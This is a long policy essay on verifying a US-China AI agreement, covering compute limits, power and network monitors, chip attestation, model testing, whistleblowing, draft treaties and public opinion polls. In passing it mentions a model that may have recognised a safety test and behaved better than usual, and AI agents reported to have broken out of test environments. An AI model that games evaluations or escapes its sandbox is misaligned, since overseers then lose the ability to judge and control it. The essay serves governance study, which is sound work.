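*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking the location of exported chips by timing their replies to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The paper treats export controls as a chance to test tools that a later AI agreement could use.

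### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If the requirement fell to a third each year, a dangerous model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,600 next year, too few for satellites to detect reliably, and 3,200 the year after. The governments could lower the limit to keep up, but each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rules and make violations harder to detect.

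Distributed training has a similar effect. A developer could split the run among 29 sites of 1,000 chips each. Each site would draw about a megawatt and use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and hotels. The sites have to exchange data as they train, which used to make this impractical, but newer methods exchange much less data. Spreading a project out creates other risks for a developer who is cheating, because it requires renting more buildings and telling more people about the secret project.

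Developers also do a growing share of their computing after the initial training, for example when they use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. A limit on initial training alone would not cover this. A company could even download an open-weight model that someone else had trained and use all its own computing to improve it. The limit should therefore cover all the computing used to train a model, including any used to train the models it was built from. A limit on training would still not cover extra computing at the time of use, when a model thinks for longer or many copies work together.

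Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit on computing can hold back a given AI ability indefinitely. They think verification is better suited to monitoring the most advanced models, so that governments can learn what new models can do and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

### Looking inside a data centre

Suppose the operator of a declared data centre says it only runs finished models for customers, which engineers call inference. A sealed device on the network cables records a short code calculated from the traffic, called a fingerprint. Inspectors later pick moments at random, and the operator has to supply the model and the customers' requests for those moments. A small computer cluster that both sides have secured repeats the work, compares the fingerprints and releases only a "pass" or "fail".

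The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If 5% of the work was secret training and they check 100 random moments, the chance that they miss all of the secret training is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for such a device. The device would not detect undeclared chips. It would also miss data that passes between chips without crossing the monitored cables. The equipment that carries this data is often built in with the chips, so tapping it would mean redesigning the hardware.

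Power sensors are simpler. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a sensor around a chip's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He then taught a program to recognize permitted work, without showing it any examples of training. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

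The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 29,000 chips with a monitor each would produce almost 80,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips. More seriously, an operator can secretly train a model while inspectors record "permitted" work, which can cause the monitor to classify training as normal. The monitor would then miss later violations without any sign of a fault.

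Chips can also keep records. A chip that runs only approved software could sign a certificate for each job, which would give inspectors the most precise evidence. But each country would have to trust security features that the other may have designed or learned to break. Individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly defeated such features. Some flaws are in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s to fix one would cost $120 billion.

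### Testing the right model

Chip records show what a developer did, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. To check that, both countries could run agreed tests, such as whether a model helps a novice make a virus. Americans can already download most leading Chinese models and test them. Chinese testers would have to reach a closed American model through its developer's servers, and the developer could secretly substitute a less dangerous model.

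Cryptography may solve this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a developer commits to a particular model and then proves that each answer came from it. The proof would not rule out the developer having a stronger model in reserve. It also would not help if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro may have done.

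The test questions may be secret too. Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run a program they have both read on their combined encrypted data and see only the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. A Chinese and an American tester could in principle do the same, if both trusted the chip.

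### People who might talk

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because they need many people. The GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors and the paper on Google's first Gemini model credits 1,254, and neither figure includes everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees part of what their employer declared, paying rewards for true reports, and having inspectors meet staff regularly in person so that nobody can quietly silence them.

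Whistleblowing needs the least new technology of any method, but it probably works less well in China. An engineer there who told American inspectors about a secret government project could be charged with betraying state secrets. An American on a classified project would also risk prison. Both countries would have to make such reports legal, and the engineer would have to believe that the protection was real. Whistleblowing will also become less effective as AI does more of the work of building AI, since a secret project will need fewer people who could report it.

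### Draft treaties

Researchers have begun to draft full agreements based on these methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, drafted one in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with seven other proposals, three of which also set a strict limit on training. The chip and power figures in the table assume the same chips and 100 days as the example above.

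| Limit on training | Chips needed to reach it | Power | Proposals that set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | One other |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | None |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | Two others |

The highest limit is the easiest to check, since a site of 290,000 chips is very hard to disguise, but it would leave developers free to train very powerful models. The lowest limit would stop nearly all frontier training. DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about three times that limit in computing in 2024. But a site of 290 chips would fit in three shipping containers, so satellites couldn't be used to find it. Scher and colleagues therefore propose gathering chips into monitored facilities, with monitoring starting at clusters of 16 H100s.

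A government in a hurry could start by switching the chips off, which is the crudest check. Inspectors can confirm far more easily that a data centre is drawing no power than that it is doing only permitted work. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that makes the rest of the system credible. The sensors and network devices are meant to make a shutdown unnecessary. It would cut off hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses the models, so few governments would accept it without an emergency.

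A pause on training that still allowed inference would be less disruptive. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) explains that checking for such a pause is technically easier than checking that each training run stays within a limit. But she warns against putting most of the field's effort into it, because only the harder kind of check would let some training continue.

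Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to need relatively little preparation. They think a cheat could get around the technical methods until research advances substantially, and that close monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. A year later the pilots were still small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware company that builds such equipment, describes a test of network taps and recomputation on a single rack of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its monitoring devices and publishes both the failures and the successes. The Asia Society analysts allow one to two years just for modest confidence-building between the two governments, so a monitored limit on training would presumably take longer.

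### What rivals can work on together

The two countries would probably have to develop the monitoring equipment jointly, since neither would trust a sealed box from the other. Many officials fear that any such work would help the rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) take up this fear in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and judge possible joint work by four risks:

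- It may advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere.
- It may help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It may reveal other secrets, such as weak points in the power grid.
- It may give the rival an opening for sabotage.

They consider research on verification relatively safe because it mostly deals with ways to confirm claims a developer has already made. The main danger is a hidden flaw that lets whoever planted it fake compliance later, and they would guard against this by publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find faults. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also fairly safe because they record what both sides already know.

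Bucknall and colleagues are more wary of shared infrastructure, because a rival could use a joint computing cluster for other purposes or tamper with it. They also consider joint work on model tests riskier, because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own models.

The last judgement is hard to reconcile with what diplomats want to do first. Bessent expected the new dialogue to cover testing methods, and the Carnegie Endowment calls methods for testing dangerous abilities one of the most valuable things the two countries could share. Its examples are tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens and whether it can deliberately evade control. Tests for evading control seem much safer to share because they reveal little about how to build a weapon, whereas a good pathogen test has to describe what a dangerous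 answer looks like.

The United States and the Soviet Union shared some nuclear safety technology and tested ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to find out whether their instruments could verify compliance with a limit on the size of tests. A similar experiment for AI would be cheap. Each side could bring sensors to a neutral laboratory and see whether the other's engineers could hide a training run from them.

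### Chinese views of inspection

Chinese scientists called for research on verification in 2024, at a meeting in Venice, and Chinese experts have begun to write about it with Western colleagues. One such joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. It divides the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that the two countries need to develop them in ways both can trust. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the scientists' dialogues, published the paper in November, so it comes from people who already favour cooperation.

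Experts closer to government have asked for less. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), neither Sun Chenghao nor Zhou Bo, both of Tsinghua University, mentions inspectors. Sun suggests only regular communication and rules for incident warnings, and Zhou hopes for common rules "if possible".

The mutual recognition of test results that Zhou Bowen suggested to TC260's working group would require no foreign inspectors. But a government hiding a dangerous model could order its own testers to pass it, so the other side would have to be able to repeat at least some of the tests.

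China lets international teams inspect its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But during negotiations on the 1996 nuclear test ban, it objected to letting one state's intelligence trigger an inspection of another. The final text allows such evidence but requires 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to approve an inspection. China would probably raise the same objection to AI inspections based on American satellite pictures.

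China has also objected to monitoring built into chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down from abroad, after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had back doors. Beijing is unlikely to accept records produced by an American company's hardware, and it may distrust even jointly designed hardware.

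Declaring its chips would also be awkward for China because an honest list would include any that had entered the country in breach of American export controls. US officials could use the list to find the smugglers, so Beijing would probably want an amnesty first. The list would also show how far China was behind the United States, which Washington could exploit in trade talks.

### What Americans fear to expose

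American companies have more to lose from inspections than Chinese ones, because they are ahead and most of their value lies in secrets. An open-weight developer such as DeepSeek eventually publishes the weights that an inspector might steal. Weights stolen from Anthropic or OpenAI would give a rival the results of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Inspectors who saw only the machines could still learn how a company connects its chips or guards its network.

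Tests carry a smaller version of the same risk, because a rival could train its own models on the answers. Americans already accuse Chinese companies of doing this with American models. A few thousand test answers would add little to the millions of exchanges those companies are said to have collected, but answers from a test designed to draw out a model's best work on hacking might each be far more useful.

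These fears have shaped American policy on inspections. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories. A Chinese negotiator could expect similar exceptions for AI, especially where a company's data centres also serve the Pentagon.

James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, doubts that arms control is the right model for AI at this stage. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he says the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations, and he would begin with standards and principles. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful and argue that governments can constrain frontier development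 in ways that independent auditors can check. Lewis is probably right about the next year or two, but negotiators will not get the data they lack unless somebody starts building the means to collect it.

### What the two governments could agree on now

Some steps need no verification because neither side loses much if the other cheats. Engineers from the two countries can compare ways to build a test environment that a model cannot escape, and each side can check the other's advice by trying it. At the October event that China Daily reported, Kyle Chan of Brookings called for "selective sharing" that could start with incidents already in the news. A false warning over the incident channel would do some harm, but experts could usually expose it within days.

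A delay in publishing dangerous open weights would need little checking, because anyone can see whether a model is available for download. A broken promise would be public within hours. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the developer had used the delay for honest testing, but they could repeat the tests once the weights were published. Satellite images could provide most of the evidence needed to check a register of data centres above 10 megawatts, and such a register would help any later agreement.

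A limit on very large training runs can be partly checked today. Inspections can be periodic because a run takes time. If inspectors visited every declared site once a month, they would catch a 100-day run with at least 70 days left, provided that they could recognise it. The other country would have time to respond before the model was finished. But the inspectors would need access that neither government appears to have offered, and they could still miss a run at a hidden site.

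An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks draws a lesson for AI from the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. If AI follows that pattern, a first agreement would cover only what outsiders can observe. It would leave out secret models inside companies, training after the initial run, and research into better algorithms, which may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

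Human control of military AI cannot be checked either. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the pledge that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would work. An inspector could confirm that a drone has a mode in which a person approves each strike, but a software update could remove that mode the next day, and satellites and power meters would not detect the change.

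## What the two publics believe about AI and about each other

A president who accepts inspections or a limit on AI development has to defend the decision at home. Most Americans want stricter control of AI, but fewer say so when a pollster mentions falling behind. People in China are much more hopeful about AI, but surveys there rarely cover extreme dangers, and censorship makes the answers harder to interpret.

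### The same questions in both countries

Every year the polling company Ipsos asks adults in about thirty countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2026, 85% of respondents in China agreed, compared with 38% in the United States and 55% across all countries surveyed, according to Malay Mail (2026).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, describes the previous year's survey in more detail. Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Among Chinese respondents, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI had risen nine percentage points since 2022, and 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% globally. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese figures but may not have published them itself.

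The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) reports that 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans said AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The Chinese figure is 16 points below the Ipsos one, possibly because "risks" sounds worse than "drawbacks", though the American figure is only three points lower. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports that 88% of Chinese respondents in the same study deliberately used AI at work and 73% were willing to trust it there. About half of the American respondents used it at work, and about half were willing to trust it.

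Trust in government is harder to compare between the two countries because Stanford's list of survey results by country has no figure for China. In 2025, only 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country on the list. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans the same year whether they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44% said yes. The 13-point difference comes from the change from "responsibly" to "effectively" and a different sample.

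### Optimism and fear of catastrophe

The Ipsos figures are weak evidence about whether people in China fear loss of control, because a person can think that AI does more good than harm and also that it might one day escape human control. An accountant in Chengdu who saves an hour a day with a chatbot would probably agree with the Ipsos statement even if she thought there was a one in twenty chance of disaster.

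American pollsters have asked directly about catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could honestly give either answer. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports that Americans are also optimistic about scientific advances and want to slow AI development but not stop it.

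The closest Chinese equivalent is *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, a survey of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Existential risk was the students' third-greatest worry about AI, after surveillance and misinformation. But when they compared AI with other possible threats to human existence, they ranked it last, according to the version that the Jamestown Foundation published.

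Despite their optimism, 85.3% of the students in the same survey wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, while 6% did not. The survey also found that 60.7% believed AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States worked together, while about a quarter thought it would be safe regardless.

Some of these students will become officials or run AI companies, so their views matter out of proportion to their number. But they are a small elite, and they answered two years before AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Since then, no published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of Chinese adults about losing control of AI, or whether they would accept slower development to prevent it.

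### What Americans would give up for safety

In September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

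People can want both AI rules and an American lead, so polls that force a choice are more useful. Gallup asked one such question with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership and so had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for rules. The polling firm Change Research asked voters in April 2026 about losing the American lead. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked its respondents about the pace of AI twice, before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

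| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
| Change Research | Stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, reported by Goddard | Slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |
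| America's New Majority Project, after the prompt about China | Limit AI development, or develop it as fast as possible | 50% to 33% for limits |

Support for caution is broadest when the question does not mention a rival. The polls differ in date, sample and much else, so the table cannot show how much mentioning China lowers support. It does suggest that Gallup's 80% overstates the support a negotiator could expect for an agreement that opponents describe as a gift to Beijing.

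Wording also affects poll results when the question doesn't mention China. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* put eight versions of a question about federal oversight to 1,007 likely voters, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute campaigns for regulation, but a clear majority supported oversight even with the least favourable wording. Some other polls also had sponsors with an interest in the issue. For example, a coalition of artists whose work AI threatens paid for the poll reported in Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*.

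In June 2026, 54% of Republicans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56% of those 65 and older saying this and 26% of those under 30.

None of these polls asked about an AI agreement with China. The closest is a University of Maryland survey on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first read arguments for and against the treaty, including that limits on America and its allies could help enemies who ignored the ban. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74% still supported the treaty after reading both sides. Voters may therefore favour a treaty even after hearing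 that enemies could cheat, at least if an agency enforces it. However, the proposed treaty covered every country, and a deal with China alone might get less support.

### How far to trust the Chinese figures

The Melbourne team surveyed people online, and online panels tend to include too many young, educated city dwellers in countries where other people are harder to reach. A farmer in Gansu who has never used a chatbot, for example, is unlikely to be included. The team reports that the differences between countries remained after it adjusted for age and education, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

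Ipsos and KPMG asked their questions directly, so Chinese respondents may also have given politically safe answers. The Chinese government promotes AI as a national priority, and people may take a question about whether AI is good as a question about government policy. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. They show half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, then ask only how many statements each person agrees with, so that people don't have to say which ones. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement.

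Neither problem is likely to explain the whole gap. If a fifth of the Chinese respondents who agreed in the Ipsos survey privately disagreed, the true figure would be 68% rather than 85%. If the panel also missed a fifth of all adults, and only half of those adults would have agreed, the figure would fall to about 64%, still 26 points above the American figure.

Translation adds a difficulty that better sampling cannot fix. A Chinese question about AI *anquan* may make people think of fraud, leaked data or foreign hackers, while an American asked about "AI safety" may think of accidents. The usual word for risk, *fengxian* (风险), is also the everyday word for the risk an investor accepts in the hope of profit. *What does the public think about AI*, a review by the British research centre GovAI, warns that survey results depend heavily on design even within one language.

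*Asterisk* suggests that some of the optimism may reflect a fear of being left behind. Someone who takes up AI out of fear would probably still tell Ipsos that it has more benefits than drawbacks. More than 24 million Chinese workers had lost jobs in state companies by the end of 1999, and many of those who could not adapt got little help. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes a "last bus" mentality that grew out of that period, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because they expect to be ruined if they miss it. In 2023 more than 250,000 people in China paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent installed on their phones, despite official warnings about its security.

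If much of the enthusiasm for AI comes from fear of being left behind, it could help or hurt an agreement. People who adopt AI because everyone else does might be relieved if everyone slowed down together, but they would hate to slow down alone.

### What each public thinks of the other

Researchers at the Carter Center and Emory University surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026, using quotas for age, gender and region. The Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports that 73% considered the United States a threat to China's national security, up from 61% the previous summer. Yet 68% said the two countries had common interests in technological innovation, 71% in global security, and only 29% in education, which people usually consider a safe subject for cooperation.

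The survey did not ask about AI safety, so some of the 68% may have been thinking of trade in phones. Still, negotiators are better off with a majority that sees common interests in the most contested subjects than with one that sees them only in student exchanges. An earlier Carter Center survey, conducted with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, found that most Chinese respondents wanted a mix of cooperation and containment towards the United States, although only 17% considered it a friend (the survey ran from April to June 2025, according to Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*).

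Americans are similarly ambivalent about China. According to Montanaro's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), they mostly see it as an economic rival that wants global dominance, but they also want strong trade with it and lower tariffs. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports that most respondents favoured greater cooperation between the two governments in a June 2025 poll for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group.

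Many Americans are also wrong about who is ahead in AI. The best models are American, but Pew found that 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called them equal and a third were not sure. This mistake could make it harder to win public support for a joint slowdown, because voters who think the United States is behind will see the slowdown as a way to keep it in second place. Beijing also sees such a proposal as a way to keep China in second place.

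### "They will never slow down"

Americans did not always see AI as a close race, and GovAI (2019) found that they underestimated AI research and development in both countries. TIME reported that by 2024 technology executives and lobbyists were repeatedly warning that regulation would give China the advantage, although a poll the magazine published that year found most voters sceptical. The Biden administration spoke of keeping advanced AI away from adversaries. President Trump then made competition itself the aim, declaring the country "in a race to achieve global dominance".

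ABC News reported that in September 2026 he used this argument against calls for regulation, saying that stricter rules could let China overtake the United States. In the same week he wrote that America was "leading China, and all others". The argument assumes that China competes hard in AI, which is plainly true, and that it would keep racing whatever the United States did, for which American officials have offered much less evidence. Z.AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek have all delayed publishing model weights for safety reasons, so it is too strong to say that China would never slow down, even if the delays were short.

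The Chinese counterpart is the suspicion that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. Chinese delegates in Geneva in 2024 were already moving the conversation from runaway AI to export controls, and state media openly made the accusation in response to Amodei's September essay. The official tone changed quickly after the presidents agreed on an AI dialogue. 中国经济网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on a state-run economic news site, welcomed the dialogue on 1 October as a way to reduce misjudgement. It still criticised countries that guard against each other and build technological barriers, but did not accuse the Americans of insincerity.

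Each claim reinforces the other. When Trump cites China as a reason not to slow down, a Chinese analyst can point to this as proof that Americans want only others to stop. An American sceptic can likewise cite the Global Times, when it calls a proposed slowdown a plot, as proof that Beijing will never agree to one.

The surveys here only partly show whether better information would weaken these beliefs. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after people considered the threat of Chinese leadership. But the pollsters repeated the question to the same people right after a prompt, and some may have guessed which answer was wanted. The group also found that only 4% of Americans trusted the Chinese Communist Party a great deal to comply with rules on AI.

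None of these polls tested whether correcting a belief about the rival raises support for cooperation. Pollsters could run such an experiment cheaply. They could split 2,000 American voters at random, tell half of them what Chinese regulators have written about loss of control and what Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and then ask everyone how likely China is to keep an agreement. A sample of that size would usually be enough to detect a shift of about six points. A Chinese version could describe Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. The answers would also give a first estimate of how likely each public thinks the other country is to hold back, which is the belief that matters most in an assurance game and which none of these polls measured.

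### Deals that have to pass twice

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also has to win approval at home from a legislature, ministries, companies or voters. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval a country's win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

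A demand that annoys the other side can make an agreement possible. Suppose, using invented figures, that Washington offers to let Chinese developers rent American chips if they accept outside testing. Chinese ministries want at least 50,000 chips in return, but Congress will tolerate no more than 30,000, so there is no deal even if both presidents want one. If Washington also demands monthly inspections of the data centres, Congress might tolerate 60,000 chips, while the Chinese ministries, which dislike inspections, might raise their minimum to 55,000. Congress and the ministries would then both accept any number between 55,000 and 60,000.

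A small win-set can also be a bargaining advantage. If the American negotiator can show that Congress would reject anything above 56,000 chips, he will probably get a deal near 55,000. But he may overestimate what he can deliver and break a promise he meant to keep, which Putnam called involuntary defection. President Clinton signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down three years later, and China has not ratified it either.

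### Washington after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their win changes little for the AI dialogue or the incident channel, which Trump can run without a vote in Congress, but it matters for anything that needs a law, money or a treaty. Congress could require companies to report escaped models to the government, or raise the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

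Democratic voters would probably accept more restraint than Republican voters. They care less about leading the world in AI, and 88% of them told Gallup they would keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly, compared with 79% of Republicans. But Trump is reluctant to add guardrails, and any law that bound American companies would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. A treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties.

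The election may have made a deal on chips harder. Beijing would want looser export controls in return for serious limits on AI, and the Biden administration introduced those controls. Democratic committee chairs could hold hearings on any concession and ask why the president had given up an American advantage. The new Congress may therefore be more willing to restrain American companies but less willing to loosen export controls so that China will restrain its own.

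Public opinion still gives the president some room to negotiate a safety agreement with Xi. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, and that few thought either party was better on the issue. An agreement could improve his standing, since eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. But his low approval on AI also gives his opponents a reason to attack the terms.

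### Public opinion in China

Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that Beijing will come to the talks with a single position because nobody outside the state can contest it. Censors have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools, and one about whether China was becoming an "AI island". When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised a planned national identity system for internet users, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. People can complain about scams or lost jobs, and a court recently ruled that a company could not dismiss a man on the grounds that AI had taken over his work. But people have no independent unions or pressure groups to turn their complaints into demands.

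Wang is right that the Chinese public's silence does not mean it consents. It is less certain that China has a single position, since its ministries disagree about AI policy and a negotiator needs their approval first. For example, the state security ministry could block a promise to let foreigners inspect data centres, and the public might never hear of it.

NCUSCR (2026), a New York organisation that promotes contact between the two countries, claimed when introducing the Carter Center's researchers that public opinion shapes how Beijing defines threats and sets its foreign policy. Public opinion probably matters most when a concession might look like weakness. Chinese schools teach that the country suffered a century of humiliation because it missed the industrial revolution. An agreement that visibly kept China second in AI would conflict with that lesson and with the slogan, which Mao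 adapted from Stalin, that those who fall behind get beaten.

When Washington threatened the visas of Chinese students and workers, 40% of respondents to a Carter Center survey wanted Beijing to restrict Americans in the same way, while 32% preferred to leave its policy unchanged. The researchers concluded that the Chinese public were "ready to deal but not back down", according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). A limit that bound both countries equally would be much easier to defend online than one that China accepted in return for a favour.

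Chinese leaders can also encourage or restrain public anger. In 1999 they let crowds throw stones at the US embassy after the Belgrade bombing. In 2001, after the collision near Hainan, they kept protesters off the streets. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that allowing protests lets Beijing show foreigners that it has little room to compromise, because stopping the crowds would be politically risky. State media made a milder shift on AI in 2026, going from talk of a "Cold War playbook" to praise for the dialogue in under three weeks. Beijing can therefore prepare its public for an agreement faster than an American president can, but Americans who hear that Chinese opinion rules out a concession have good reason to ask whether the government stirred up that opinion.

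### Translators and their choices

Very few American officials read Chinese, so most learn about Chinese views of AI from a handful of translators. Stanford's DigiChina project and newsletters such as ChinAI and Geopolitechs translate or explain Chinese texts. Between 10 September and 29 October 2026 alone, Concordia AI published four briefings and a long analysis of open-weight models, covering the regulator's warnings, the new safety framework and the summit.

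The official study guide to the 2024 Third Plenum resolution covers AI safety in more detail than the resolution itself, which gives it one clause. Ng pointed English speakers to the guide in a talk that autumn, since those who read only the resolution might conclude that the leadership had little to say on the subject. The guide, which Xi helped to edit, calls for preventing risks in advance and reducing them as far as possible, and it refers favourably to European AI law and some American safety standards.

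Sceptics object that accurate translations can still mislead if the selection is unrepresentative. Suppose Chinese officials make 1,000 public statements about AI in a year, and 50 of them mention loss of control. If a newsletter translates those 50 and 50 others, half of the statements its readers see mention loss of control, compared with 5% of all the statements officials made. An analyst who wanted to alarm Congress could likewise pick 50 statements about overtaking America and translate them just as accurately.

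MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) openly selects encouraging statements, including a warning that AI could in the long term cause human extinction. MIRI wants an international halt to dangerous AI development, so it has a reason to show that China might agree to one. The collection shows that such statements exist, but not how common they are.

Concordia AI also wants cooperation, and since it works in Beijing it presumably has to be careful about how it criticises the government. But its newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the think tank CAICT gave loss of control a fairly low priority and found weak safeguards in most of the Chinese coding models it tested. An organisation that wanted only to reassure Americans would have left both out. Translators could also say how binding each text is and how many similar texts they passed over.

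Visiting China can help analysts learn what documents leave out. Three of the analysts who worked on Graylin and colleagues' report went to Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026, where they could ask developers how they were coping without the best chips. But fewer Americans are preparing for such work. The Carter Center notes that American students have been slow to return to China since the pandemic, and it takes years to train someone who can read a Chinese technical standard and explain it to a senator.

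Most of these projects also translate only from Chinese into English. A Chinese engineer who wants to know what Amodei proposed may well read about it first in the Global Times, which quoted his demands on chips at length. A full Chinese translation of his essay would let her judge for herself whether the proposal was a plot, because it would include his plan to admit outside evaluators and slow down his own company.
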